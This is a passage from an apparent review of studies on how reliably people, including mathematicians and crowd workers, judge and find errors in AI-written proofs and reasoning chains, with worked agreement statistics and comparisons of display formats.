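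Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, found similarly low agreement about free-text explanations. Their system, G-Defense, breaks a news claim into smaller claims, generates a case for and against each, and explains whether the whole claim is true, half-true or false. Five adults rated explanations by G-Defense and other systems for 30 claims on four scales from 1 to 5. The scales covered whether an explanation fitted the claim's true status (misleadingness), added background or context (informativeness), seemed valid and logical (soundness), and was grammatical and easy to follow (readability).

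| Scale | Alpha | Alpha after normalizing | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Agreement was highest for misleadingness, probably because that rating depends on a fact about the claim. The alpha of 0.13 for soundness matters most for judging reasoning, because the soundness scale comes closest to measuring whether the justification is good.

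Wang and colleagues defend their ratings by arguing that people use rating scales differently but rank the systems in much the same order. They therefore also report alpha adjusted for those differences, and Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people ranked the systems. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) had already argued in *Agreement is overrated* that researchers should report correlation as well as agreement when people evaluate machine-written text.

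### The same ranking from different scores

A small example shows how the defence can be right. Two raters score three justifications from 1 to 5.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| First justification | 5 | 3 |
| Second justification | 4 | 2 |
| Third justification | 3 | 1 |

The raters never give a justification the same score, but they rank all three in the same order. Alpha for numerical scores uses squared differences, and the two scores for each justification differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 1 − 4/4 = 0. If we subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores, both sets become 1, 0 and −1, and alpha rises to 1.

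In Wang and colleagues' data, the adjustment helped much less. Alpha rose from 0.13 to 0.30 for soundness and hardly changed for misleadingness. Differences in how people used the scales explain some of the disagreement, as Wang and colleagues say, but most of it remained after the adjustment.

The rankings were more similar, but W overstates their similarity. With five raters, W averages 0.2 if everyone ranks the systems at random. The average rank correlation between two raters is (5W − 1)/4, so the W values of 0.64 to 0.79 correspond to correlations of 0.55 to 0.74, which are still far better than chance.

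### When a ranking is enough

The defence works best when researchers only want to know which system is better. If the same people rate every system, a strict rater lowers all the scores without changing their order. Averaging over many justifications also removes much of the noise in single ratings. But the same people need to rate both systems. If Rater A had scored only the second justification and Rater B only the first, the second would have scored 4 and the first 3, even though both raters think the first is better.

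A high W can also come from easy comparisons. If five people agree on which of seven systems is best and which is worst, but order the other five systems at random, W will average about 0.71, which is higher than three of the four values in Wang and colleagues' study. Some of the comparisons in that study were easy, because one system only extracted separate sentences from news reports and another was given the correct verdict on each claim. W doesn't show how far the raters agreed on the more important question of whether G-Defense is better than its predecessor, L-Defense.

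*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) offers a more direct test: repeating the whole study. If one system is significantly better than another in the first study, the second study should rank them in the same order. The stable ranking probability is how often this holds for every such pair. A study with a low alpha could still pass this test, and its ranking would then be useful.

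### When one justification has to pass or fail

A ranking isn't enough to decide whether a single justification is acceptable. If 3 is the pass mark in the example, Rater A accepts all three justifications and Rater B accepts only the first. Their perfect agreement on the order doesn't show which of them has the right standard. All three could also be wrong, because people can rank bad justifications as consistently as good ones.

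People may not rank individual texts alike. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five people compared short texts written to counter a claim. Kendall's W averaged 0.38 for persuasiveness and 0.24 for how shareable the texts were, which with five raters correspond to average correlations of about 0.22 and 0.05. Each person saw each text only two or three times, which lowers W, so real agreement was probably higher. Still, these results give little reason to assume that people who rank systems alike will also rank single texts alike.

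Averaging over several raters helps with single justifications too. If *r* is the reliability of one rater's score, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists rated explanations by several language models. For the model on which they agreed most, reliability was 0.138 for a single rating and 0.444 for the average of all five, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Reaching 0.8 would take about 25 pathologists. Even then, the average would show only pathologists' typical opinion of an explanation, and the researchers would still have to choose a pass mark.

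Some researchers settle disagreements between annotators with a fixed rule. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, the final score was always the lower of the two annotators' scores. The researchers intended this to be a stricter standard, and it is, but the result still depends on who the annotators are.

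## Do experts agree more than other raters?

The five pathologists who rated language models' explanations hardly agreed in their scores, even though they were experts. This was probably partly because people can mean many things by a good explanation. Expertise is more likely to lead to agreement in mathematics, because a proof is supposed to establish its conclusion completely, and mathematicians spend years learning to tell whether it does.

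### Mathematicians reading human proofs

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, even though the material was elementary for them. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

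Mathematicians who had accepted the argument usually kept their verdict when Inglis and colleagues showed them a reason that others had given for rejecting it. Anyone who had missed the gap would normally have changed their mind on seeing it, so these mathematicians more likely had a different threshold and thought the gap too small to matter. Some may also have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given.

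Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. One argument is enough to establish that, but measuring how often the standards conflict takes several. For *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The table uses the acceptance rates reported for that study in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021). The last column is the chance that two mathematicians picked at random would agree.

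| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two typical textbook proofs | Over 98% | Over 96% |
| Computer-assisted proof | 62% | 53% |
| Purely visual proof | 39% | 52% |
| Argument from examples alone | None | 100% |

Two mathematicians would agree about half the time on the visual and computer-assisted proofs, as they would by guessing at random. The mathematicians regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. They agreed almost completely on the typical proofs and on the argument that was clearly not a proof.

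It isn't obvious which group machine-written proofs belong to. They usually look like textbook proofs, but Abouzaid and colleagues' referees often found the hardest step rushed. Mathematicians may differ on how much of a hard step an author can skip.

Mathematicians' judgments of a proof can also depend on who they think wrote it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians, whose evaluations of identical arguments changed depending on whether the researchers attributed them to a mathematician or a student. A reader may assume that a colleague could fill a gap but want a student to show the missing step. Studies of machine-written proofs often hide which model wrote each one, which prevents favouritism between models. But graders still know that no person wrote the proof, and they may be less willing to give it the benefit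 of the doubt.

### Grading machine-written proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why, and they could consult an official solution where one existed.

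Dekoninck and colleagues wrote the grading guidelines with the judges and revised them after a pilot in which four judges graded about 300 proofs. The guidelines defined how many mistakes and what kinds of omission a proof could contain and still count as correct. Judges could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, and could mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of proofs.

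Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. About 43% of all the proofs were correct. If the double-graded proofs were typical, the judges would have agreed on about 51% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.80. That is very good for judgments of long reasoning chains. Most disagreements happened because a judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented them.

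From the agreement rate, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often one judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives *p* ≈ 5%. The estimate depends heavily on the judges making errors independently. If another 5% of proofs contained a flaw that both judges always missed, agreement would rise slightly, to about 91%, but each judge's real error rate would be nearly 10%.

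The judges may have shared blind spots, because partway through the project they began to see summaries in which the model o4-mini listed possible problems with each proof. Judges said these summaries helped them find errors. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the judges' verdicts had moved closer to o4-mini's own and found no significant change. But two judges who focus mainly on the problems listed in the same summary could still both miss a flaw elsewhere in the proof.

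In other studies, experts give a score. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts with competition experience marked 435 machine-written proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts practised together before they started. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion.

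The other 12.5% of comparisons differed by at least two points, which can be a lot. In the marking scheme for one olympiad problem, each of three main steps, such as proving the final lemma, earns two points. A one-point difference can also matter if someone later counts only a 7 as correct.

Exact agreement on marks can be much lower, as studies of students' work show. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders gave the same mark to only 32.3% of 65 free-form answers. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers with a shared rubric matched on about 45% of 171 answers, and differences of several marks were common. These figures are consistent with the 90.4%, because two graders who would both call an answer "mostly right, with a gap" can easily take off different amounts for the gap.

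A rubric also doesn't stop experts from applying their own standards. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 evaluators, all with at least some PhD-level training, to grade university-level proofs. The rubric allowed any step that a specialist would find trivial. In complex analysis, evaluators often accepted unstated steps in standard calculations. Elsewhere they took off 0.5 to 0.75 points out of 1 when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the central derivation.

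Gonzalez and colleagues take those deductions as evidence that experts enforce the standards of an undergraduate course even when nobody asks them to. That may be right, but the rubric could justify some of the penalties. If the theorem contains the whole difficulty of the problem, citing it skips the only nontrivial step.

### When specialists referee research

Competition judges can usually compare a proof with a known solution. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees judged research proofs in their own fields, choosing among "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject". According to the editors' summaries, the referees were unanimous in their recommendations on more than half of the 39 proofs and clearly split on only a few.

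When the referees differed, they mostly saw the same gap. In one proof about matroids, abstract structures that generalise the idea of independence, the AI system wrongly attributed a key fact to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but proving it would take substantial work, so they debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. On another problem, both referees thought the mathematics was correct, but one wanted minor revisions for unclear wording and the other called the proof essentially flawless.

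Subject knowledge helped the referees find errors. One proof cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that there can be exceptions with total probability zero. The whole argument depended on the difference. The editors note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, yet all three referees recommended rejection. In another case, an AI system invented a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and attributed it to a real paper, and all three referees noticed.

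The referees worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions, though the editors told them to reach their own judgments. Some of their agreement may come from those conversations, so it is weaker evidence of whether experts working separately would agree.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Computers can do part of this work if an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. If the check succeeds, nobody has to search the proof for errors or decide whether a gap is small enough to accept.

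People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what its author intended. Someone who wants a theorem about all real numbers but writes it for whole numbers can get a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A worse mistake is to write assumptions that contradict each other, because the program would then accept a proof of any conclusion.

In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) applied a similar check to human-written reasoning chains from P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in which each step of a chain cites the premises it uses. Researchers use such chains as references, so a model that departs from them may look wrong. People had also cross-checked the chains before P-FOLIO was released.

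The problems already had versions in formal logic, but the steps did not, so Ansari and Liza had a language model, o3-mini, translate each step and told it to preserve any mistakes. They then used a logic program, Z3, to test whether each step followed from the premises or earlier steps that it cited. If a step failed, they tested it again with all of the problem's premises. They examined the remaining failures by hand.

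| Result for the 1,305 steps that Z3 tested | Steps |
|---|---|
| Followed from the cited support | 1,075 |
| Followed only with all the premises | 191 |
| Didn't follow: the person reasoned wrongly | 21 |
| Didn't follow: o3-mini mistranslated the step | 11 |
| Didn't follow: the dataset's formal version of the problem was wrong | 7 |

Of the 386 chains, 202 (52.3%) passed completely, 173 had at least one step that didn't pass, and 11 never established the required answer. Most of the failures came from incomplete citations. In one problem, the first premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second is that he belonged to two parliaments. The chain concludes that some German politician belonged to both parliaments but cites only the second premise, and a human reader would fill in the first without noticing.

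The share of steps that failed is 17.6% if a step must follow from what it cites, 3.0% if it may use any premise, and 1.6% if only human reasoning errors count.

Some of those errors would be easy for a rater to miss. One premise is that the song "As It Was" is not all of the following: classical, something Max listens to, and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it isn't from the 12th century. That is obviously true of a Harry Styles song, but it doesn't follow from the premise, which rules out only the combination of all three.

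In other cases the error was in the formal version. One premise says that Bob is a businessman, but the dataset's formula uses "business person", which could also mean a businesswoman. The step "Bob is a businessman" therefore failed, although it only repeats the premise. A successful check can also be misleading. Ansari and Liza examined 50 of the steps that passed and found four translations that didn't match the original sentence, though most of these mismatches were probably harmless.

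The results may also make P-FOLIO look better than it is, because Ansari and Liza excluded 354 problems whose formal premises didn't support the official answer.

### Experts outside mathematics

Most subjects have no proof checker like Lean, and some questions about a reasoning chain are hard even for specialists. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tracks what a chain has established at each step and flags apparent failures. The chains came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, working on logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks. Four researchers in natural language processing, who had the option of leaving a case undecided, confirmed 110 of 176 flagged failures.

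The share the annotators confirmed varied widely by type of failure: 78% for unsupported deductions, 77% for continuing to search after reaching a correct answer, 64% for repetition and 32% for "underthinking", which means abandoning an approach that could still have worked. To confirm underthinking, a reader has to know whether the abandoned approach would have led to a solution, and the chain rarely shows this. The rate was low even though Li and colleagues gave the annotators the program's record of the reasoning behind the abandoned approach.

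These percentages measure how often people agreed with a program, not with each other. They do suggest that the annotators weren't just approving whatever they saw. The annotators agreed with only 9% of the flags when steps were marked as unsupported by a process reward model, which is a model trained to score individual steps.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, three evaluators judged puzzle reasoning and agreed about 91% of the time. The researchers divided 50 chains into sentences. For each sentence, the evaluators identified the premise and the conclusion, judged both, and chose one of five categories, such as "fortuitous correctness", where a flawed premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion.

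Roughly half the steps were sound and nearly a fifth only restated something. At about those proportions, chance agreement would be around 30%, so 91% agreement corresponds to a kappa of nearly 0.9. The puzzles probably made agreement easier, since each one states nearly everything a solver needs. The rule to mark an error when unsure probably helped too, by pushing doubtful cases toward the same label.

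Experts agreed less often when they had to decide what the evidence could show. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded claims by an AI agent that measures quantum devices. They agreed exactly on 94 of 145 items (64.8%), below the minimum of 70% that the researchers had predicted in a sealed statement.

Even that figure leaves out the items that either expert called unverifiable. The first expert called 24 items unverifiable and the second called 51, but only 8 items were on both lists. The first expert had marked 32 of the second's 51 as correct. If "unverifiable" counts as a verdict, the experts agreed on 102 of all 212 items, or 48%. Both still scored every session in which the agent had its full collection of reference material above the two sessions in which it didn't.

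Some expert disagreements are harmless. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), clinical experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Their answers matched directly for 326 of 500 questions in the main group, and kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across three levels of question. Of the disputes that went to adjudication, 39.2% involved equivalent answers, 36.4% made no clinical difference, and 8.4% were clinically significant.

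### Expertise, training or an easier task?

Expertise may not explain the difference between these figures and the results from crowd workers, such as the kappa of 0.37 in eQASC, because the studies also differ in how the raters prepared and what they had to decide.

| Study | Raters | Preparation | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 former olympiad competitors | Pilot and written guidelines | Correct or incorrect proof | 90.4% |
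| Ma and colleagues | Five people with competition experience | Joint practice and a marking scheme | Score from 0 to 7 | 87.5% within one point |
| *PHANTOM RECALL* | Three evaluators | Written step-by-step guidelines | Type of step | About 91% |
| *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* | Two reviewers | Shared rubric | Mark for a student's answer | About 45% exact |

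Davies and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of expertise. They collected 175 short explanations, by students and mathematicians, of what mathematicians mean by proof. Judges saw two explanations at a time and chose the better one, without being given criteria. The judges were 29 mathematicians and ten people who hadn't studied mathematics past age 16. The researchers repeatedly split each group in half and compared the two halves' rankings. The typical correlation was 0.68 for the mathematicians and 0.39 for the others.

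Both groups did the same task, and each explanation received a similar number of judgments, so expertise is the most likely cause of the gap. But each non-expert half contained only five people, so one unusual judge had more influence.

The correlation between the experts' and non-experts' rankings was 0.54. Davies and colleagues take this modest correlation as a sign that the experts were judging mathematical content and not just prose. But noise within each group also lowers the correlation, and a standard correction for noise raises it to about 0.8. This suggests that the non-experts had a broadly similar idea of a good explanation but applied it much less consistently.

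Training differs from expertise because it can give raters a rule for borderline cases that knowledge alone doesn't settle. The mathematicians in Inglis and colleagues' study knew their subject well but still disagreed about a gap in elementary calculus. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges had a rule about acceptable omissions, and most of their remaining disagreements were about errors that someone had missed. Chu and colleagues' annotators agreed closely, which suggests that training can also help raters without rare expertise. In the RDTE study, the researchers were experts and had written their own checklist, but their ratings reached an alpha of only 0.53.

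The task may matter as much as either. Experts can't recover information that a chain leaves out, such as the abandoned approaches in *ARBOR*, and a marking scheme with many levels gives even careful graders more ways to differ. Letting raters abstain also raises agreement because it removes the cases they find hardest. The 90.4% agreement on olympiad proofs covers only proofs that both judges were willing to grade, and *HERA*'s 64.8% covers only claims that both experts thought they could check.

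## Can people find the faulty step?

Two experts can agree about a chain because both missed the same error. Researchers can detect such misses by planting the error themselves. They put an error in one step of a correct chain, mix it with unaltered chains, and ask people which are wrong. They then calculate a detection rate, the share of flawed chains that people flag, and a false-alarm rate, the share of correct chains that people flag.

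### Why one rate isn't enough

For *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 crowd workers each read one chain about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some chains were clean, and in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 39.4% of the chains with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean chains.

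Suppose that people with these rates read 100 chains, of which 20 are flawed.

| Reader | Flawed chains flagged (of 20) | Sound chains flagged (of 80) | Share of flags that are right | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 80 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20 |
| Average worker, if every flaw is a missing step | 8 | 12 | 40% | 76 |
| Average worker, if every flaw is a contradiction | 14 | 12 | 54% | 82 |

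Flagging every chain gives a perfect detection rate but doesn't help separate faulty chains from sound ones. For missing steps, a reader who flags nothing gets more verdicts right than the average worker, despite finding no errors. The results also depend on how common errors are. If 50 of the 100 chains had a missing step, the average worker would flag 20 of them and 8 sound ones, so about 70% of the flags would be right instead of 40%.

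False alarms also make the detection rate look better than it is. The workers didn't have to say what the error was, so some may have flagged a flawed chain for an unrelated reason. If they would have flagged 15.5% of chains anyway, only about 28% of them noticed a missing step. The researchers add that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention, in which case accepting the chain was reasonable.

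### Text, program or graph

Asking readers to name the faulty step makes lucky guesses less likely. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to do this for solutions to grade-school maths problems. One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The solutions had four to seven steps, and there were nine kinds of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a bad unit conversion.

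Each student judged ten solutions, all in one of four formats:

- ordinary text
- interactive text, which shows one step at a time
- a program-like view, in which each step is a line of simplified code
- a graph, in which arrows connect the quantities in the problem to the results calculated from them

The three interactive formats also put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. Students who marked a solution incorrect had to enter the number of the faulty step.

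| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like view | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on verdicts and on finding the step. The differences in verdicts among the three could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that a graph is better than the other two. It also can't separate the graph from the colours and the summary that came with it. No two formats differed significantly in time. (The paper gives exactly the same test statistic for verdicts, steps and times, which is probably a copying mistake.)

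The main weakness is that nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who clicked "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues call the verdict scores error detection rates, but the scores also include the one correct solution. They don't state a false-alarm rate, although a chart in the appendix includes the correct solutions.

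The scores still limit how many errors each group could have caught. Students who read ordinary text gave 7.35 correct verdicts out of ten on average. If they all accepted the correct solution, they caught 71% of the errors, and if they all rejected it, they caught 82%. The limits for the graph group are 84% and 95%, so it caught more errors whatever the false-alarm rates were. The other two interactive groups may not have caught more, because their ranges overlap with the one for ordinary text.

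It is unclear whether the graph also made students reject more correct solutions. Each group gave only about 31 verdicts on correct solutions, so even an exact figure would have a margin of error of perhaps 15 points. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced set covering all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions, which might have tired the students. They could have avoided needing 18 by showing each student five flawed solutions and five correct ones, and varying the kinds of error between students.

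### Plans and smaller questions

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) counted false alarms in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They had GPT-5 solve each problem in six formats: a direct answer, a plain chain of steps, a vote among several chains, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions, and a general template applied to the case. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts from several texts, and a typical solution had about four steps.

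Fifty people took part. In the error-finding task, each saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. They named the faulty step or chose "no error" or "I cannot determine". At the end they said which format had been most helpful overall, though five saw no difference.

| Format | Flawed chains flagged | Sound chains flagged | Right step, among those who named one | Called most helpful |
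|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Plain chain | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Vote among chains | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller questions, while plain chains help them more with checking. But people caught nearly all the errors in every format, and the detection rate was slightly lower for plain chains than for the others. The high rates may partly come from the design, which counted "I cannot determine" as a flag and let people who saw the same problem six times compare a flawed chain with a sound one.

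The case for plain chains therefore rests on false alarms and on finding the faulty step. The false-alarm evidence is weak, because plans produced five false alarms in 26 and plain chains two, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The evidence on finding the step is much stronger, since 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 is very unlikely to be luck. But readers did nearly as well on this measure with smaller questions as with plain chains, so the problem seems to lie with plans and templates, not with structure in general. A plan may state a wrong idea and then repeat it when carrying it out, so a reader could easily name the wrong place.

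The preference for plans is also slight, at 13 votes against 11 each for plain chains and smaller questions. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, plain chains got the most votes, 16 of 50. For showing where the reasoning went wrong, 13 people chose smaller questions and 10 chose plain chains. People also found the faulty step most often in those two formats.

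People often found the faulty step without identifying what was wrong with it, such as an incorrect calculation or a false assumption. Across all formats, they named the right step 109 times, but they also chose the right description of the error in only 43 of those cases.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Plain text came last in one study and did best in the other, but the studies compared it with different formats. The earlier study, by Zhou and colleagues, included a graph and buttons for moving through the steps, while the study by Lim and colleagues included plans. Zhou and colleagues also kept the reasoning the same across formats, whereas Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new solution for each one. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, wording and detail may explain some of their results.

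Both results could be right. A display that shows where each number comes from saves the reader some searching, while a plan adds text that the reader also has to check.

The two studies could also detect different effects. Nine in ten of Zhou and colleagues' solutions were flawed, so their scores mostly reflect how many errors people missed. Lim and colleagues' participants missed very few errors, so their formats could differ only in false alarms and in how well people located the error. Even for plain text, the rates of finding the faulty step differ widely, at 66% and 95%. The second task was probably easier, with shorter solutions and repeated problems, and the 95% excludes people who flagged a flawed chain without naming a step.

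Researchers could compare the two kinds of change directly by showing the same chains as text and as graphs, each with and without a plan. Half of the chains would be sound.

### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error is usually confined to one step, but a model's own mistakes often aren't. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of the failed maths solutions it examined contained a false equation. In many of the others, the model misread the question or correctly carried out the wrong plan. In one, it multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem didn't call for, and made no mistakes after that. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will approve that solution.

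Even when one step contains a real error, people may not agree on which step it is. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions by three leading models to very hard physics questions and did not plant any errors. In a pilot, six annotators independently judged 18 solutions. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed.

| Judgment | Agreement |
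|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
| Which step has the first error | 43.4% |
| Which step, allowing a difference of one | 64.3% |

If the annotators' mistakes were independent, 43.4% agreement means that at most about two thirds of their answers about the step can have been right. The difficulty of the physics must explain some of this, but the annotators also had to decide what counts as an error. In their discussions, they disagreed most about exploration, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count false claims made along the way as errors, but not the failed approach itself. They also decided not to treat a plausible claim as false just because it wasn't fully justified. The mathematicians in Pandit and colleagues' study, who required every step to be justified, could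 have rejected a step containing such a claim.

### How readers work through a long chain

The chains in both format studies were short, but today's reasoning models can write a hundred steps or more and correct themselves as they go. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users how they deal with such chains. The users, aged 21 to 31, examined a chain with errors and then answered an online survey.

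The readers started in different places. One considered whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition, on the theory that a model repeats itself where it is having trouble. Lim and colleagues found similar disagreement when they asked people which step mattered most for the answer. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format, even though the chains had only about four steps. If readers can't agree on which of four steps is most important, they will probably skim a long chain in different ways and miss different errors.

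Several users complained that the chain was too long and had no summary. One said the model tended to forget the logic it had used earlier. Four users had trouble connecting conclusions to the statements behind them when the chain branched or revised an earlier step. When a model withdraws a number, the reader has to work out which later steps still use it, and in a long chain these can be pages away.

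One user also searched the web to verify a step, and another compared the reasoning with their own knowledge and other sources. Searching is more useful for checking a factual claim, such as the year a telescope was launched, than an inference, which readers usually have to work through themselves. The survey doesn't show how often people check facts or inferences, because it only records what nine people said about their habits, and most of them inspect chains more than an ordinary user would.

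### A tool that marks suspicious steps

Chen and colleagues used these answers to design ReasonDiag, a program that splits a chain into sentences and identifies which sentences depend on others. It checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It then draws the chain as a diagram, with suspected errors in red and lines connecting them to the later steps that rely on them.

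To test the error detector, ten annotators labelled the 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 chains. On average across the chains, ReasonDiag caught 80.1% of the faulty sentences, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5, when simply asked to find the errors with a prompt from an earlier study, caught 65.8%, and 43.2% of the sentences it flagged were faulty.

At its average rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences in a chain of 100 with 10 errors. Eight of those flags would be right and 18 would be false alarms. A reader could check the 26 flagged sentences instead of all 100, but would miss two errors. Chen and colleagues chose to favour detection because a false flag takes a reader some effort to check, while a missed error may go unnoticed.

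Nearly half of the false flags came from earlier false flags. In one chain, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers. ReasonDiag found a web source about a related but different claim, treated it as a refutation, and then marked 18 sentences in a row as faulty. A reader can dismiss the rest after checking the first sentence, but only if they know enough mathematics to see that it is true.

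Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two long chains. One chain was about how many times a New York Yankees player batted in 1977. A participant followed the red lines back and found that the model had first given its statistics with remarks like "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the statistics as established facts, with no sign of this doubt, although the model had found no new evidence.

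Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct, though one said that finding the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning. These opinions can't show that the tool improves on careful reading, because the study had no group that read the same chains as plain text and doesn't report how many errors people found. Lim and colleagues needed a count to see even the small differences between opinions and results in their study.

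### Hard to read, useful for training

A chain that is hard for people to read can still be useful to a machine. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of chain for questions about overlapping dates, such as who employed a man while he was working at a certain university. The first was the raw output of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini turned that output into the second and third, a summary and an explanation. A simple rule produced the fourth, which only named the relation between the two periods and quoted the fact that gave the answer.

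One hundred people, 25 for each kind, read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives three of the ratings.

| Kind of chain | Helped me understand the conclusion | Had no major gaps | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's output | 3.31 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.53 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.29 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Rule-made chain | 4.86 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

People rated DeepSeek-R1's output lowest on every question about clarity and found it the most demanding to read. Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of chain. Three of the four answered most accurately after training on DeepSeek-R1's output. The rule-made chains, which people found clearest, gave the worst results.

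Training on correct steps did not reliably make a model more accurate either. In a related experiment, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on rule-made chains with correct steps, and another copy on chains with deliberately wrong steps but right answers. The first copy answered 52.9% of the date questions correctly, and the second 63.9%. On another set of questions, the copy trained on correct steps did better, by 26.3% to 20.3%. A developer who picks chains for their effect on accuracy may therefore choose some that are wrong or that people find hard to follow.

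The ratings don't show which kind of chain is easiest to check, because nobody asked the participants to look for errors. A short, clear chain can still contain an error. One of Bhambri and colleagues' models, trained on the correct rule-made chains, had to name a man's other employer while he was at a university from 1965 to 1966. It quoted the right fact, that he worked for a museum from 1964 to 1975, and gave the right answer, but it described the two periods as equal.

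## Do people accept wrong chains because they are persuasive?

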